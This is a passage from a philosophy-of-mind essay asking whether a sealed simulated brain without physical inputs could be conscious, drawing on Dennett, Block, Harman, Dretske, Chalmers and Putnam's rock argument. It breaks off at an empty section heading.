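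To show why lost time would matter, Dennett imagines two machines running the same program. One is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the real world. He says one could therefore call the fast machine a mind but not the slow one.

This is very close to the view that Bates reported, with beer cans in place of paper tape. But Bates's version is about consciousness, and in *Fast Thinking* Dennett says he is leaving a full discussion of consciousness for another occasion. On his account, a slow system lacks practical intelligence, the ability to work out what is happening soon enough to fend for itself. One of his examples shows how different this is from consciousness. He mentions a suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease have brains that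 are drastically slowed but otherwise normal. The slowness would be crippling, but it would hardly be a reason to think that the patients had no experiences.

Dennett later connected speed with consciousness, though cautiously. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, he cites the earlier paper and allows that a robot without organic parts might be too ungainly "to execute some task critical for consciousness". He calls this conceivable but unlikely, and he does not name the task.

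Dennett saw a shorter step from intelligence to consciousness than most people do. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he doubts that sentience is an extra ingredient beyond a creature's sensitivities and the uses it makes of them. If being conscious consists in having enough such abilities, a machine too slow to have them is not conscious. Someone who thinks of experience as a further fact about a system has much less reason to accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, holding that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that slowness mainly misleads observers. Waving a magnet by hand makes electromagnetic waves too slow for anyone to see, but it would be a mistake to conclude that light is not made of such waves.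 We may be making the same mistake when we see no understanding in a very slow computation.

Dennett warns against a similar error in *Kinds of Minds* and calls it "timescale chauvinism". If someone filmed a quick-witted person at 30,000 frames per second and projected the film at 30, a clever reply would come out a thousand times too slowly, and nobody would have the patience to notice that it was clever. Martians who thought thousands or millions of times faster than we do might mistake us for something like trees. Plebe (2023) likewise holds in *Plant sentience* that the slowness of plants makes their sentience hard to imagine but does not rule it out.

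Dennett concludes that a mind's speed matters only relative to the events it has to deal with. He argues that an absolute minimum speed, like the one for escaping the Earth's gravity, would need a theory of why running a system faster should turn it into a mind. The theories he can think of are jokes, such as one that credits heat from friction between the moving parts.

### Slowing the world down

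Bates's comparison with a Nyquist limit can be worked out in numbers. Suppose a simulated brain samples its surroundings once every simulated millisecond. (Living senses do not take regular snapshots, but a program that advances in steps has to do something like it.) At full speed that is 1,000 samples a second, enough to register changes of up to 500 cycles per second, or 500 Hz. Now run the brain 1,000 times too slowly and connect it to a camera in a real street. It samples once a second and can register only changes below 0.5 Hz. If Δ is the simulated time between samples and the brain runs k times too slowly, the limit is

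f = 1/(2kΔ).

Faster events might be misleading, not necessarily invisible as Bates put it. If someone waved 0.9 times a second, each sample would catch the hand a little earlier in its cycle than the last, and the wave would seem to take ten seconds. Acting would be harder still. A reaction that takes a fifth of a simulated second would take 200 real seconds, so a robot that tripped would lie on the ground for over three minutes before it put out a hand.

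A virtual world can slow down too. If it runs m times slower than the real world, the limit measured in the virtual world's own time is m/(2kΔ). When m equals k, this is 1/(2Δ), the same limit as for a brain running at full speed.

| How much too slowly the brain runs | Real time between samples | Fastest change it registers in the physical world | Fastest change it registers in an equally slow virtual world |
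|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 millisecond | 500 cycles per second | 500 cycles per simulated second |
| 1,000 times | 1 second | 1 cycle in 2 seconds | 500 cycles per simulated second |
| 1 million times (the beer cans) | about 17 minutes | 1 cycle in about 33 minutes | 500 cycles per simulated second |
| 3.2 billion times (a century for each second of brain activity) | 36.5 days | 1 cycle in 73 days | 500 cycles per simulated second |

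Even the machine in the bottom row could in principle detect the seasons, though a hundred winters would pass in each second the simulated person experienced.

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett says that slowing down the outside world would help a slow machine as much as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense". It does not make sense for the physical world, because nobody can make stones fall or light travel a thousand times more slowly. This is why he says in *Kinds of Minds* that useful brains have to meet quite definite minimum speeds. But a simulated world can be slowed to match a simulated brain, because the program can advance the world by one step each time it advances the brain by one.

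So the speed argument does not support the real-world requirement, and for a slow simulated brain it favours the virtual world. Such a brain fails Dennett's test if it controls a robot, because it cannot act in time, but it passes in a virtual world that runs at the brain's speed.

Part of the objection still holds, because a slow simulated person could not follow a conversation with us or see anything useful in a live video of a street. If intelligence means coping with *our* surroundings, that person would have little of it. Someone could also insist that absolute speed affects experience, a view Chalmers accepts is coherent. But that would count equally against a slow brain in a robot, and not at all against a fast brain in a virtual world.

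A defender of the real-world requirement might instead argue that Dennett's fast machine can steer a body through the real world, and that steering one through a virtual world takes less skill. That may be true if the virtual world is much simpler, but a copied adult brain would still have the original's skills, even though it would have no occasion to use some of them.

### The finger in the sand

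Slowing a simulated world down does not make it easier to build, and Dennett thought building one was close to hopeless. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he asks you to imagine that scientists removed your brain while you slept, put it in a vat and set out to convince you that you still have a body. They start with easy things, sending music down the nerves from your ears, then adding gentle warmth along your front and the prickle of sand against your back. You seem to be lying on a beach, blind and paralysed.

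Next they let you wiggle one finger. This is harder to simulate, because how the sand should feel depends on how you decide to move. The scientists could try to work out the right sensations as you go, but Dennett says that no computer could do this in real time. They could also prepare every response in advance and play back the right one, but there are too many to store, a problem computer scientists call a combinatorial explosion.

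Suppose the finger can make ten distinguishable movements in each tenth of a second. One second allows 10<sup>10</sup> different sequences of movement, and ten seconds allow 10<sup>100</sup>, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A simulator therefore couldn't store a recorded response to every sequence, even for one finger and a patch of sand.

But a program needs no library if it tracks the sand's present state and has a rule for how a finger changes it, because it can compute each response on demand. Over the same ten seconds, it has to calculate 100 responses, one for each movement that actually occurs. The number of calculations grows in proportion to time, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

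Dennett's remaining objection to computing on demand was that the calculation would take too long. He was writing about a living brain, which cannot be paused while the computer works, but a simulated brain can be. The program can spend an hour computing the sand, advance the brain by a millisecond, and repeat. The simulated person will not notice the pauses because nothing in the brain changes during them. The need for real-time answers is therefore a serious obstacle to putting a living human brain in a computed world, but not, in principle, to running a sealed simulation.

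The calculations could still be enormous. Dennett says that someone who scratches a suspicious coin, rings it and watches it catch the light takes in more information in a second or two than a Cray supercomputer could organise in a year. Computers have improved a great deal since 1991, but it is still much easier to hand over a counterfeit coin than to simulate one in that much detail. Designers of flight simulators had found the same thing, so they put the pilot in a real cockpit on hydraulic lifters. Dennett's general advice is to let a real object, even a plaster copy, store the information about itself. He wanted Cog to learn from real things for the same practical reason.

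### How modest the world can be

The scientists in Dennett's story need a convincing environment because they have to fool someone who is free to investigate and remembers an ordinary life. Finney's proposal needs only an adequate one, so Dennett's argument has little force against it. Dennett remarks that if the scientists can do no better than condemn you to a lifetime of playing *Donkey Kong*, an early and very simple video game, "they are evil scientists indeed." The joke assumes that a person with nothing but *Donkey Kong* would still be conscious and able to suffer.

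He goes further at the start of the story, before the scientists have supplied any input. Dennett mentions evidence that a brain cut off from all its senses might wake up by itself, though some people assume it would stay in a coma. He supposes that if yours woke up, you would find yourself blind, deaf and completely numb, with no sense of which way up you were. This is hard to reconcile with the view Bates attributed to him, that interaction is critical, unless past interaction is enough. Dennett was only setting up a thought experiment and did not defend the supposition, but it puts him on Finney's side about the deprivation booth.

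The same chapter contains an idea that reduces the computation needed to run a virtual world. Dennett asks how a brain can produce a detailed hallucination when a team of animators with computers would struggle to, and he answers with a party game. One player leaves the room, believing that a guest is about to describe a dream to the others, and returns to reconstruct it by asking yes-or-no questions. There is no dream, and the guests say yes if the last letter of the question is in the first half of the alphabet and no otherwise, except that they may not contradict an earlier answer. The answers produce a bizarre and often obscene story that nobody composed. Dennett suggests that dreams and hallucinations may arise similarly. On this account, the brain constantly tests guesses about what is out there, and when it mistakes random noise for confirmation, its worries and expectations supply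 the content.

He presents this as a sketch, not a proof. He draws from it the principle that a brain only has to satisfy its "epistemic hunger", meaning whatever curiosity it has at the moment. In a virtual world, this means that nothing has to be behind a house if the subject never looks there. Dennett points out that an illusionist with access to the victim's intentions could prepare just the material the victim was about to examine. The program running a sealed simulation has that access, because the brain's commands to its virtual eyes and hands are data in the same machine. It could compute the back of a coin when the hand starts to turn it over.

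To stay consistent, the program would have to remember what it had already shown, but that record grows only with what the subject explores. Consistency may not even be necessary. In dreams, as Dennett says, a farmhouse in Vermont turns into a bank in Puerto Rico, and the dreamer seldom minds and still has experiences. If a brain can have experiences in such an unstable world, it would be odd to require a stable, detailed virtual world before accepting that a simulated brain in it is conscious.

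The environment could be very small for a test of whether consciousness needs interaction. One virtual finger and some crude sand would let the brain's output change its input. But this would probably not be enough to grow a mind. The dreamer's brain can supply a farmhouse and a bank because it has spent years in a world with such things in it, and Dennett wanted a long infancy for Cog because he thought there was no practical way to program in everything a child picks up. An infant, simulated or living, would have very little to learn from with only one finger and a patch of sand.

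## Where a mind's inputs and outputs are drawn

A simulated brain can act on a virtual environment, for example by moving a virtual finger through virtual sand, if signals passing between two parts of a program count as outputs and inputs. Functionalists have to decide whether they do, because they define mental states partly by their outside causes and their effects. If an input has to be an event in physical surroundings, a sealed simulation has no inputs, and a functionalist could deny that it is conscious without adding anything to the theory.

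Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), shows how much of a functionalist definition rests on inputs and outputs. Take a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes people say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. To turn this into a definition of pain, a functionalist replaces the words "pain" and "worry" with variables:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁ ∃F₂ [T(F₁, F₂, skin damage, "ouch", wrinkled brow) and x has F₁].

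Here ∃ means "there is" and T is the toy theory. In words, x is in a state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes both an "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. Anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch" that fits this definition and feels nothing, so the real theory would have to be far richer. But even in a richer theory, variables replace all the mental words, and only the words for inputs and outputs still refer to anything specific.

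### Block's dilemma

A functionalist who describes inputs and outputs physically can exclude creatures that have minds. Those who start from common sense usually mention light and sound reaching the eyes and ears, and movements of the arms and legs. But snakes have no arms or legs, and we can easily imagine creatures that communicate through magnetic fields. Those who start from scientific psychology can mention signals in sensory and motor neurons instead, but then nothing without neurons could have a mind, not even the silicon Martian. Block calls this mistake chauvinism. Joining the inputs of every known species with "or" would not help much, because the list would still leave out creatures that might have existed, and it would not explain what these species share that makes them feel pain.

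The alternative is to number the inputs and outputs without specifying what they are. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to match his own functional organisation. The sheik may choose any economic quantities to stand for his mental states, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes for granted that Bolivia's economy could not have a mind, however strangely someone rearranged it. He calls the mistake of attributing minds to things that lack them liberalism.

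Block doubts that any physical description could avoid both mistakes, and gives the example of a person so badly burned that they can communicate only through their brain waves. Other people read the pattern produced by an exciting thought as a dot in Morse code, and the pattern produced by a dull thought as a dash. They reply with electrical bursts that give the patient long or short afterimages. The patient's brain is then part of its own input and output equipment. Functionalists hold that mental states could occur in indefinitely many materials, so they should expect the same of inputs and outputs. Block does not claim to have refuted functionalism, but he thinks anyone who believes a suitable description exists now has to sketch one.

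The Bolivian example gives functionalists a reason to require physical inputs that is unrelated to virtual worlds, so such a requirement might be principled. But it would have to allow for the burned patient, who receives messages as electrical activity inside the skull. The simulated brain's inputs are also electrical activity, in a computer. A functionalist who accepts the patient's inputs and does not insist on neurons needs some further reason to reject the simulation's. Excluding inputs that a program produces would not supply that reason, and it would raise the awkward question of whether the patient's inputs would still count if a program started to compose the messages.

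Excluding the economy does not require physical inputs either. William Lycan, another functionalist, proposed that a mental state must serve a purpose in the system that has it, as a heart does in a body. The sheik's fifth derivative presumably serves no purpose in Bolivia. One could also deny that such contrived quantities carry out the right computation.

Functionalists had already tried excluding unwanted cases by stipulation. When Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, he added that a creature cannot feel pain if it divides into parts that each have the organisation needed to feel pain. This excluded swarms of bees. Block calls such stipulations ad hoc. He considers an improved version, which forbids such parts only if they play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation. To test it, he imagines a region of space where tiny people fly ships the size of electrons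 and protons, and the ships together behave exactly like ordinary matter. A human explorer settles there, eats the food and breathes the air, and after a few years consists mostly of ships. The explorer's synapses work as they always did, and Block sees no reason to think that the explorer has stopped feeling pain. Putnam did not explain why sentient parts should prevent the whole from feeling, so his clause gives no basis for treating the explorer as an exception.

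### Which line counts

Whether a sealed simulation has inputs depends on where one draws the line around the mind. Block faced a similar problem when he imagined a nation of people with radios controlling an artificial body. A flood of the Yangtze would disrupt the nation in a way that no flood could disrupt a human brain, so the nation might seem to have inputs that a person lacks. Block answers that whoever describes a system decides what counts as its inputs, and he counts only the nerve signals in the artificial body. Functionalism requires a system to have the right organisation under at least one way of drawing the line, and no system would have it under all of them.

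A simulated brain constantly receives inputs from its simulated body and world, even if the simulation is "sealed", meaning that nothing enters the computer from outside. Whether the simulation has inputs therefore depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the brain or the whole computer. Similarly, hardly anything crosses the walls of a locked room, but a great deal passes between the room and a person inside it, and nobody would use the walls to decide whether the person is conscious. Someone who thinks that the simulation lacks inputs has to explain why the outer boundary matters for the computer but not for the room.

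### Short arms and long arms

A functionalist who has chosen the inner line can still describe what crosses it in two ways, which Block (1986), in *Advertisement for Semantics for Psychology*, calls short-armed and long-armed. Short-armed roles stop at about the skin. Their inputs are stimulation of the sense organs, or the signals those organs send on, and their outputs are movements or the brain signals that would cause them. Block notes that using brain signals as outputs allows for thoughts in a disembodied brain. Long-armed roles extend to objects. Gilbert Harman, who defended them, held that a concept is the concept of red partly because of how it is involved in seeing red things.

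Harman supported this with the example of an air conditioner's thermostat. Its program can be described without mentioning temperature or cooling: input A leads to output X, input C leads to output Y, and input B does nothing. Nobody could work out from this description what the system is for. We would also need to know that A normally results from a temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit and C from one below 68, and that X and Y turn the cooling on and off. Harman thought that a psychology confined to the nervous system would leave us just as ignorant about people. It could not even distinguish seeing from hallucinating, since that difference depends on the person's surroundings.

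This gives functionalists an independent reason to care about surroundings, for people as much as for machines. But Harman required only an actual *or possible* environment. One of his examples is a device that uses radar signals to work out where guns should fire to hit enemy planes. Engineers testing it on a bench, with no radar or guns attached, still describe it as calculating where planes will be, because they have its normal use in mind. Harman thought we understand what is happening in a disembodied brain in the same way, by imagining it as part of a person in ordinary surroundings. On this account, a state can keep its long-arm role after contact with the objects has ended.

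Block doubts that long arms add anything except a theory of what words and thoughts refer to. He uses Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam concluded that people on Earth were nevertheless thinking about H₂O and their twins about XYZ. This is content externalism, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the subject.

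Suppose that an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." The message is false, even though the astronaut is looking at XYZ. To get this result, Harman tied the role of the astronaut's concept to the astronaut's normal surroundings on Earth. Block replies that one could end Harman's long-arm roles at the skin and combine the resulting short-arm roles with an ordinary theory of reference. The two views might then differ only in words. If Block is right, whether a role extends past the skin affects what a thought is about, but it would take a separate argument to show that it affects experience.

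### One signal from three sources

Suppose the engineer who switched a person's optic nerve between a camera and a computer sends the nerve the same one-second pattern of signals on three days. On Monday the signals come from a camera pointed at an apple, on Tuesday from a recording of Monday's signals, and on Wednesday from a program that computes a virtual apple.

| Source of the signals | If inputs are light falling on the eyes | Short-arm role | Long-arm role, for someone raised among physical apples | Long-arm role, for someone raised among virtual apples |
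|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No input | Same state | Accurate | Mistaken |
| File | No input | Same state | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Virtual apple | No input | Same state | Mistaken | Accurate |

A functionalist who counts only light falling on the eyes as visual input also has to reject input from a camera or from an implant that bypasses the eyes. A camera would at least meet Stevan Harnad's requirement for transducers, which are devices that turn energy such as light into signals.

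For the short-arm functionalist, the three days are alike. Block (1997) points out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that a state's role includes what the state would have done if the inputs had been different, but this depends on the brain, which is the same on all three days. The days do differ if the engineer lets the signals continue and the person looks left. With a camera that follows the eyes, or a program that takes account of their movement, the apple moves to the right of the scene, while the recording continues as before. A short-arm functionalist can therefore treat a recording differently from a world that responds, but has no basis for distinguishing a physical world from a virtual one that responds equally well.

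The long-arm functionalist does separate them, but only into accurate and mistaken states. Someone who grew up with physical apples is in a state that normally responds to physical apples, so on Wednesday they seem to see one and are wrong. Making a mistake about an apple still takes a mind. For someone raised in a virtual world, it is Monday's camera that misleads. (The last column assumes that there really are virtual apples to perceive, which some philosophers deny.)

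### A brain in a vat

The verdicts on the apple concern meaning. Schweizer, in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, distinguishes the content of a person's beliefs and desires from their conscious experience, and both from the structure of their mental processing. An example from Block shows how content might differ while experience stays the same. He imagines a newly made cell-for-cell copy of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The copy would describe the day just as well, but he does not remember it, because he never had a bar mitzvah. Block takes functionalism to be a theory only of "narrow" states, which depend on what is within the person. Remembering is not narrow, since it requires a past. A headache seems to be narrow, because it is hard to believe that the copy would lack the original's headache merely because the copy is new.

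A brain in a vat, like the one in Dennett's beach story, is now the usual way to raise doubts about the external world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*. Earlier arguments used a dream or an evil demon, but dreams may be less coherent than waking life, and the demon's powers are mysterious.

In 1981 Putnam used content externalism to argue that a person's thought "I am a brain in a vat" could not be true. He supposed that the brains had always been in vats, with a machine tending them.

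1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its users have the right sort of causal connection with things of that kind.
2. Brains that have always been in vats have no such connection with vats. Their word "vat" responds to something in the machine's program.
3. So when one of them thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" does not refer to vats, and the thought is not true.

A brain removed from its body last night is different, because its owner has encountered real vats, or at least people who have encountered them.

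Putnam allows that the same words and images could pass through the brains' minds as pass through ours, and concludes only that the words would refer to other things. His argument therefore does not show that the brains are unconscious. Whether a living brain would stay conscious in a vat is a question for biology. If Putnam is right, a simulated person who has only ever known a virtual world cannot think about our apples. A functionalist could accept this and still expect that person to have experiences.

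### Does experience depend on surroundings?

Some philosophers extend externalism to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* includes an argument that three claims can't all be true: content externalism, representationalism (the view that what an experience is like depends on how it represents the world), and the claim that people who are the same inside have the same experiences.

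The exact form of representationalism matters here. Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that experiences that feel different must differ in content. The second is the converse, that experiences that differ in content must feel different. Suppose that two people with identical brains have experiences with different contents because their surroundings differ. The second claim implies that their experiences also feel different. Someone who accepts only the first can say that the experiences feel the same.

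Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and Lycan all deny that being in the same internal state guarantees having the same experience. *Intentionality and Qualia* also defends this position, but acknowledges that many philosophers think a person's local physical state must settle what their experience is like. One argument for the externalists' position appeals to attention. Harman said that when you look at a tree and try to attend to your experience of it, you find only features of the tree, such as the brown of its bark. If an experience consists in representing things as being a certain way, and representing depends on the outside world, then experience depends on the outside world too.

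Dretske explained representation in terms of function. A petrol gauge represents the level in the tank because its function is to show that level. If a whirlwind threw together a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his Toyota, the duplicate's gauge would have no function and would represent nothing. Natural selection gave our senses their functions, so on this view experience depends on an evolutionary history.

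In Donald Davidson's Swampman story, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Davidson denied that it could recognise anyone or mean anything by its words, since it had never met anyone or learned a word. Dretske went further and accepted that Swampman would have no experiences. It would feel no pain if it broke a leg, even though it would scream and its brain would do whatever Davidson's would have done.

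Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject Dretske's theory. Tye avoids the problem by basing a state's content on what the state would respond to in conditions that suit the creature, a requirement that a creature without a past can meet. Joe Levine suggested a compromise about thought, on which Swampman lacks our concept of water but may have a concept of watery stuff. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* rejects this compromise. Harman considered a similar case, a duplicate that forms by chance in outer space, and said that it would be arbitrary whether we took its thoughts to be about water or XYZ. Such arbitrariness is easy to accept about the word "water" but much harder to accept about whether someone with a broken leg is in pain.

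Dretske's theory is nevertheless principled, because it has a reason for looking beyond the brain and applies to humans and machines alike. But it requires a history. Physical surroundings are not enough, since Swampman walks among physical trees and still, according to Dretske, has no experiences. They may not be necessary either, because if simulated creatures reproduced and competed in a virtual world for long enough, selection could give their senses functions there. A scanned brain also has a stronger claim to experience than Swampman. Its makers copy each part because of what the original part did, as a factory copies a gauge that works, so Dretske's followers could say that the copies inherit the originals' functions. The theory most clearly rules out experience in a simulated brain that came together by accident, and it would do so even if that brain were in a robot.

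### Moving into virtual reality

Suppose someone moves permanently into virtual reality, with a computer supplying everything they see, hear and feel. On the first day, their evolutionary history and the surroundings in which they formed their concepts are the same as before. Dretske and Harman therefore have no reason to say that the person loses consciousness. They can say that the person seems to see apples and is mistaken, like the astronaut in the sea of XYZ.

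The content might later change, as in Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment. Everything on Inverted Earth has the opposite colour to its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow, but the people call it "blue". Someone takes you there in your sleep and puts lenses in your eyes that reverse the colours again, so you wake up and notice no difference. After enough years among these people, your word "blue" and the visual states that go with it will be about yellow things. If what an experience is like changes with its content, the look of the sky has changed too, without your noticing. Block finds this incredible and concludes that there is more to experience than content.

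Harman accepted that a person who had adapted perfectly to such lenses would see colours just as others around them did. He pointed out that people who wear lenses that turn everything upside down report that things tend to look the right way up again as they adapt. These reports support his view less than they seem to, because the wearers notice a change when they put the lenses on and learn new ways of moving, whereas the traveller to Inverted Earth never has to adapt to anything. Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that the functions evolution gave the senses do not change within one lifetime.

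The person in virtual reality resembles the traveller. After twenty years there, their visual states might be about virtual apples instead of physical ones, and an externalist might infer that their experience had changed in some way. But that would be a change from one experience to another. To show that the experience would disappear, the externalist would have to argue that a virtual world contains nothing for their visual states to represent.

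### Whether virtual objects are real

Chalmers denies that virtual worlds are empty in this way. In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that virtual objects are digital objects, data structures that exist in a computer and have effects there. The data for a virtual apple affect the data for the virtual table it falls on, and they affect the simulated brain through the simulated eye. A simulated person who looks at the apple is therefore seeing something real, although it is not an ordinary apple. Similarly, if the word "vat" as used by Putnam's brains refers to something in the program, many of their everyday beliefs could be true.

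If so, a simulated brain already interacts with something physical. Chalmers also compares his position with Kant's view that we can know the relations between things but not the things in themselves. If we know physical apples only through their relations, and virtual apples stand in corresponding relations, it is hard to see why only the physical ones should count as real.

The philosopher David Bentley Hart attacked the book in *Reality Minus* (The New Atlantis, 2022). He agrees that if conscious beings could live together in a simulated world and affect one another, they and their world would be as real as anything made of molecules. But he denies that such beings could exist. He argues that a computer is like a book, which contains ink, paper and glue and has meaning only for writers and readers. The computer contains only mechanical processes, which amount to computations only for the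 people who write the code and read the results. If he is right, the machine contains no data structure for a simulated brain to perceive.

Hart's objection, like the comparison with simulated rain, counts equally against a simulated brain in a robot. Chalmers's reply to Searle and Harnad also applies to it, since the states of a running program, unlike words on a page, act on one another. Hart would have to show that this activity has no computational structure of its own.

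Another objection concerns only the simulated brain's world. Some philosophers think virtual objects are fictional, like the bear when children pretend that a tree stump is a bear. The computer's memory cells are real, as the stump is, but a virtual apple stored in them is not. This view is plausible if the program saves work by computing only what the subject examines. An uneaten virtual apple may then have no core, while a physical apple has one whether or not anyone looks. The program might also use the same block of data for every apple in an orchard.

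The comparison with make-believe works less well for someone who has always lived in the virtual world. Children who pretend that a stump is a bear know that it isn't one, whereas the simulated person is not pretending. The objection may still show that what the person sees is less like an apple than they suppose, or even that nothing there should be called an apple. It does not show that nothing is there, because something in the machine causes the apple-like signals, changes when the person acts, and then causes different signals. An externalist such as Tye, who ties the content of experience to what regularly causes it, would need a further reason to insist that the cause be outside the computer.

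## Whether a sealed simulation carries out any definite computation

If running the right program makes a machine conscious, there has to be a fact about which program the machine is running. Outside inputs might help settle this. A robot's cameras respond to light and its motors move real limbs, however anyone interprets them, but a sealed simulation has no such connections. If we could describe a machine without them equally well as running any program, a functionalist would have a reason to deny that a sealed simulation is conscious. The reason would be principled because it would come from an account of what computation is and would apply to brains as well as computers.

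### Putnam's rock

By 1988 Hilary Putnam had turned against the functionalism of his earlier papers. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton that takes no inputs. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A simple one alternates between two states, going through A, B, A, B in four steps.

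Between 12:00 and 12:04, a rock passes through four ranges of physical states, one per minute, labelled s1 to s4 in order. If A means "s1 or s3" and B means "s2 or s4", the rock is in A for the first minute, B for the second, A for the third and B for the fourth, as the automaton requires. The method works for any other run. For example, the rock matches A, B, C, A if A means "s1 or s4", B means s2 and C means s3.

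A sealed simulation, taken as a whole, is a very large automaton without inputs. By Putnam's method, a rock would therefore carry out every step the simulation takes in an afternoon. If the right computation is enough for experience, the rock would also have the simulated person's experiences. Oron Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that each human brain would carry out infinitely many organisations too, and so should have every possible mind at once.

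The argument works only if the rock is never in exactly the same state twice. Otherwise, one physical state might have to count as both A and B. Putnam thought that natural clocks such as the solar system guaranteed this, because their gravity and radiation reach every ordinary object and leave it slightly different at each moment. Chrisley argues in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1995) that they might not. Signals from two clocks could cancel out, and a device that only flips between two states has too few states to match an automaton with three. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers accepts the assumption anyway, because the conclusion would be bad enough even if it held only for objects that never repeat a state.

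Many people feel that the interpreter does all the computing here. Chrisley imagines someone who claims that a steel ball is running Mycin, an early expert system, and supports the claim with a key that translates states of the ball into states of the program. If the key takes up a thousand times as much disk space as Mycin, the person with the key is running Mycin, not the ball. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, notes that a list of whole numbers could "run" any program in the same way, with 1 standing for the first step, 2 for the second and so on. These examples suggest that something is wrong with Putnam's matching, but identifying the problem requires an account of implementation.

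### What inputs add

A tiny system that Kanai and Ma use as an example shows why inputs make the matching harder. It has two parts, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step,

next x = y, and next y = x XOR u,

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. These rules give every state two possible successors.

| Present state (x, y) | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 |
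|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the system starts at 0, 1 and the input stays at 0, it alternates between 0, 1 and 1, 0. If we call these states A and B, the rock has already matched this run. But a system that follows the rules would also have gone from A to 1, 1 if the input had been 1, and nothing about the rock's four minutes ensures that it would have made a corresponding change. Without inputs, a run is a single sequence of states that eventually repeats, and one can match any series of distinct physical states to it. With an input of 0 or 1 at each step, there are 1,024 possible input histories after ten steps, and the rock has been through at most one of them.

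Putnam agreed that his result does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, because we cannot call just anything an input. Chrisley develops this point by treating computation as embedded in surroundings, with inputs and outputs that we specify in advance. If the specified output is a character on a video display, his office wall is not running a program with that output, because changes in the wall do not affect the display. An interpreter who waited to see what the wall did, and then called that the output, could always claim success but never predict anything.

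This is a real argument for requiring outside connections, and it has nothing to do with virtual worlds. It falls short because it constrains only the machine's inputs and outputs. Putnam went on to claim that any system with the right inputs and outputs carries out the automaton, whatever happens inside it. If so, functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers finds that something close to this claim is true of simple automata. He compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. Suppose the first machine also records its inputs and has a dial, a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is put. Each history of inputs then leaves the first machine in a different state, which an interpreter can pair with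 the state the second machine would have reached. By this standard, the first machine is testing for primes. By the same standard, two people with the same behavioural dispositions would be mentally alike as long as both carried a video camera and a dial.

Putting a simulated brain in a robot would settle what its inputs and outputs are, but functionalists care about what happens between them. They need a further condition on the machine's internal workings, whether or not it has cameras.

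### Chalmers's conditions

One of Chalmers's conditions is that the machine would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that did not occur. Whenever the machine is in A, however it got there, being in A must reliably cause it to enter B, so it isn't enough that B followed A twice on one afternoon. The rock fails this test because a little more sunshine at 12:01 could have put it in a state that was neither A nor B. The machine must also have physical states for the parts of the rule that it never used. If the rule includes an unused step from C to D, the machine must have a physical state for C that would have led to the one for D.

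Chalmers shows that an object can meet this condition with only a dial and a clock that ticks reliably whatever happens around it. With the dial at 1, an interpreter pairs the clock's successive readings with the successive states of the actual run. If the run never reaches C, the interpreter pairs C with the first reading when the dial is at 2, D with the second, and so on. Every conditional the automaton requires, of the form "if it were in this state, it would go into that one", is then true of the object. Most objects probably contain something usable as a clock and something usable as a dial, so Putnam's conclusion holds almost unchanged for automata without inputs.

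Chalmers concludes that such automata are unsuited to describing a mind, because each of their states is a single item with no parts. He replaces them with the kind he uses to describe a brain, in which each state is a list of values and each value has its own physical region. The rules must hold for every combination of values, even those that never occur. In the two-part example, one region would have to serve as x and another as y. If y were 1, x would have to become 1 at the next step, and if someone changed y to 0, x would have to become 0. A clock and a dial cannot do this, because the same clock would have to stand for both x and y.

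The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the number of parts grows. Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values. It has 10<sup>1000</sup> states, and each must lead to the right one of 10<sup>1000</sup> successors. The chance that an arbitrary assignment of a wall's states would satisfy all these rules is less than one in 10<sup>1000</sup> raised to the power 10<sup>1000</sup>, and a brain has far more than 1,000 parts.

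Cheating is still possible in theory if each part of a system keeps a record of every part's history, so that an interpreter always has a new state to label. With only three parts, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times longer after 100 steps. They would soon outgrow the universe, so no such system will ever be found. Chalmers admits that one would meet his definition and that this is a flaw. He suggests also requiring that the same mechanism operate each time a rule applies, but leaves the details open.

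### Whether outside inputs are still needed

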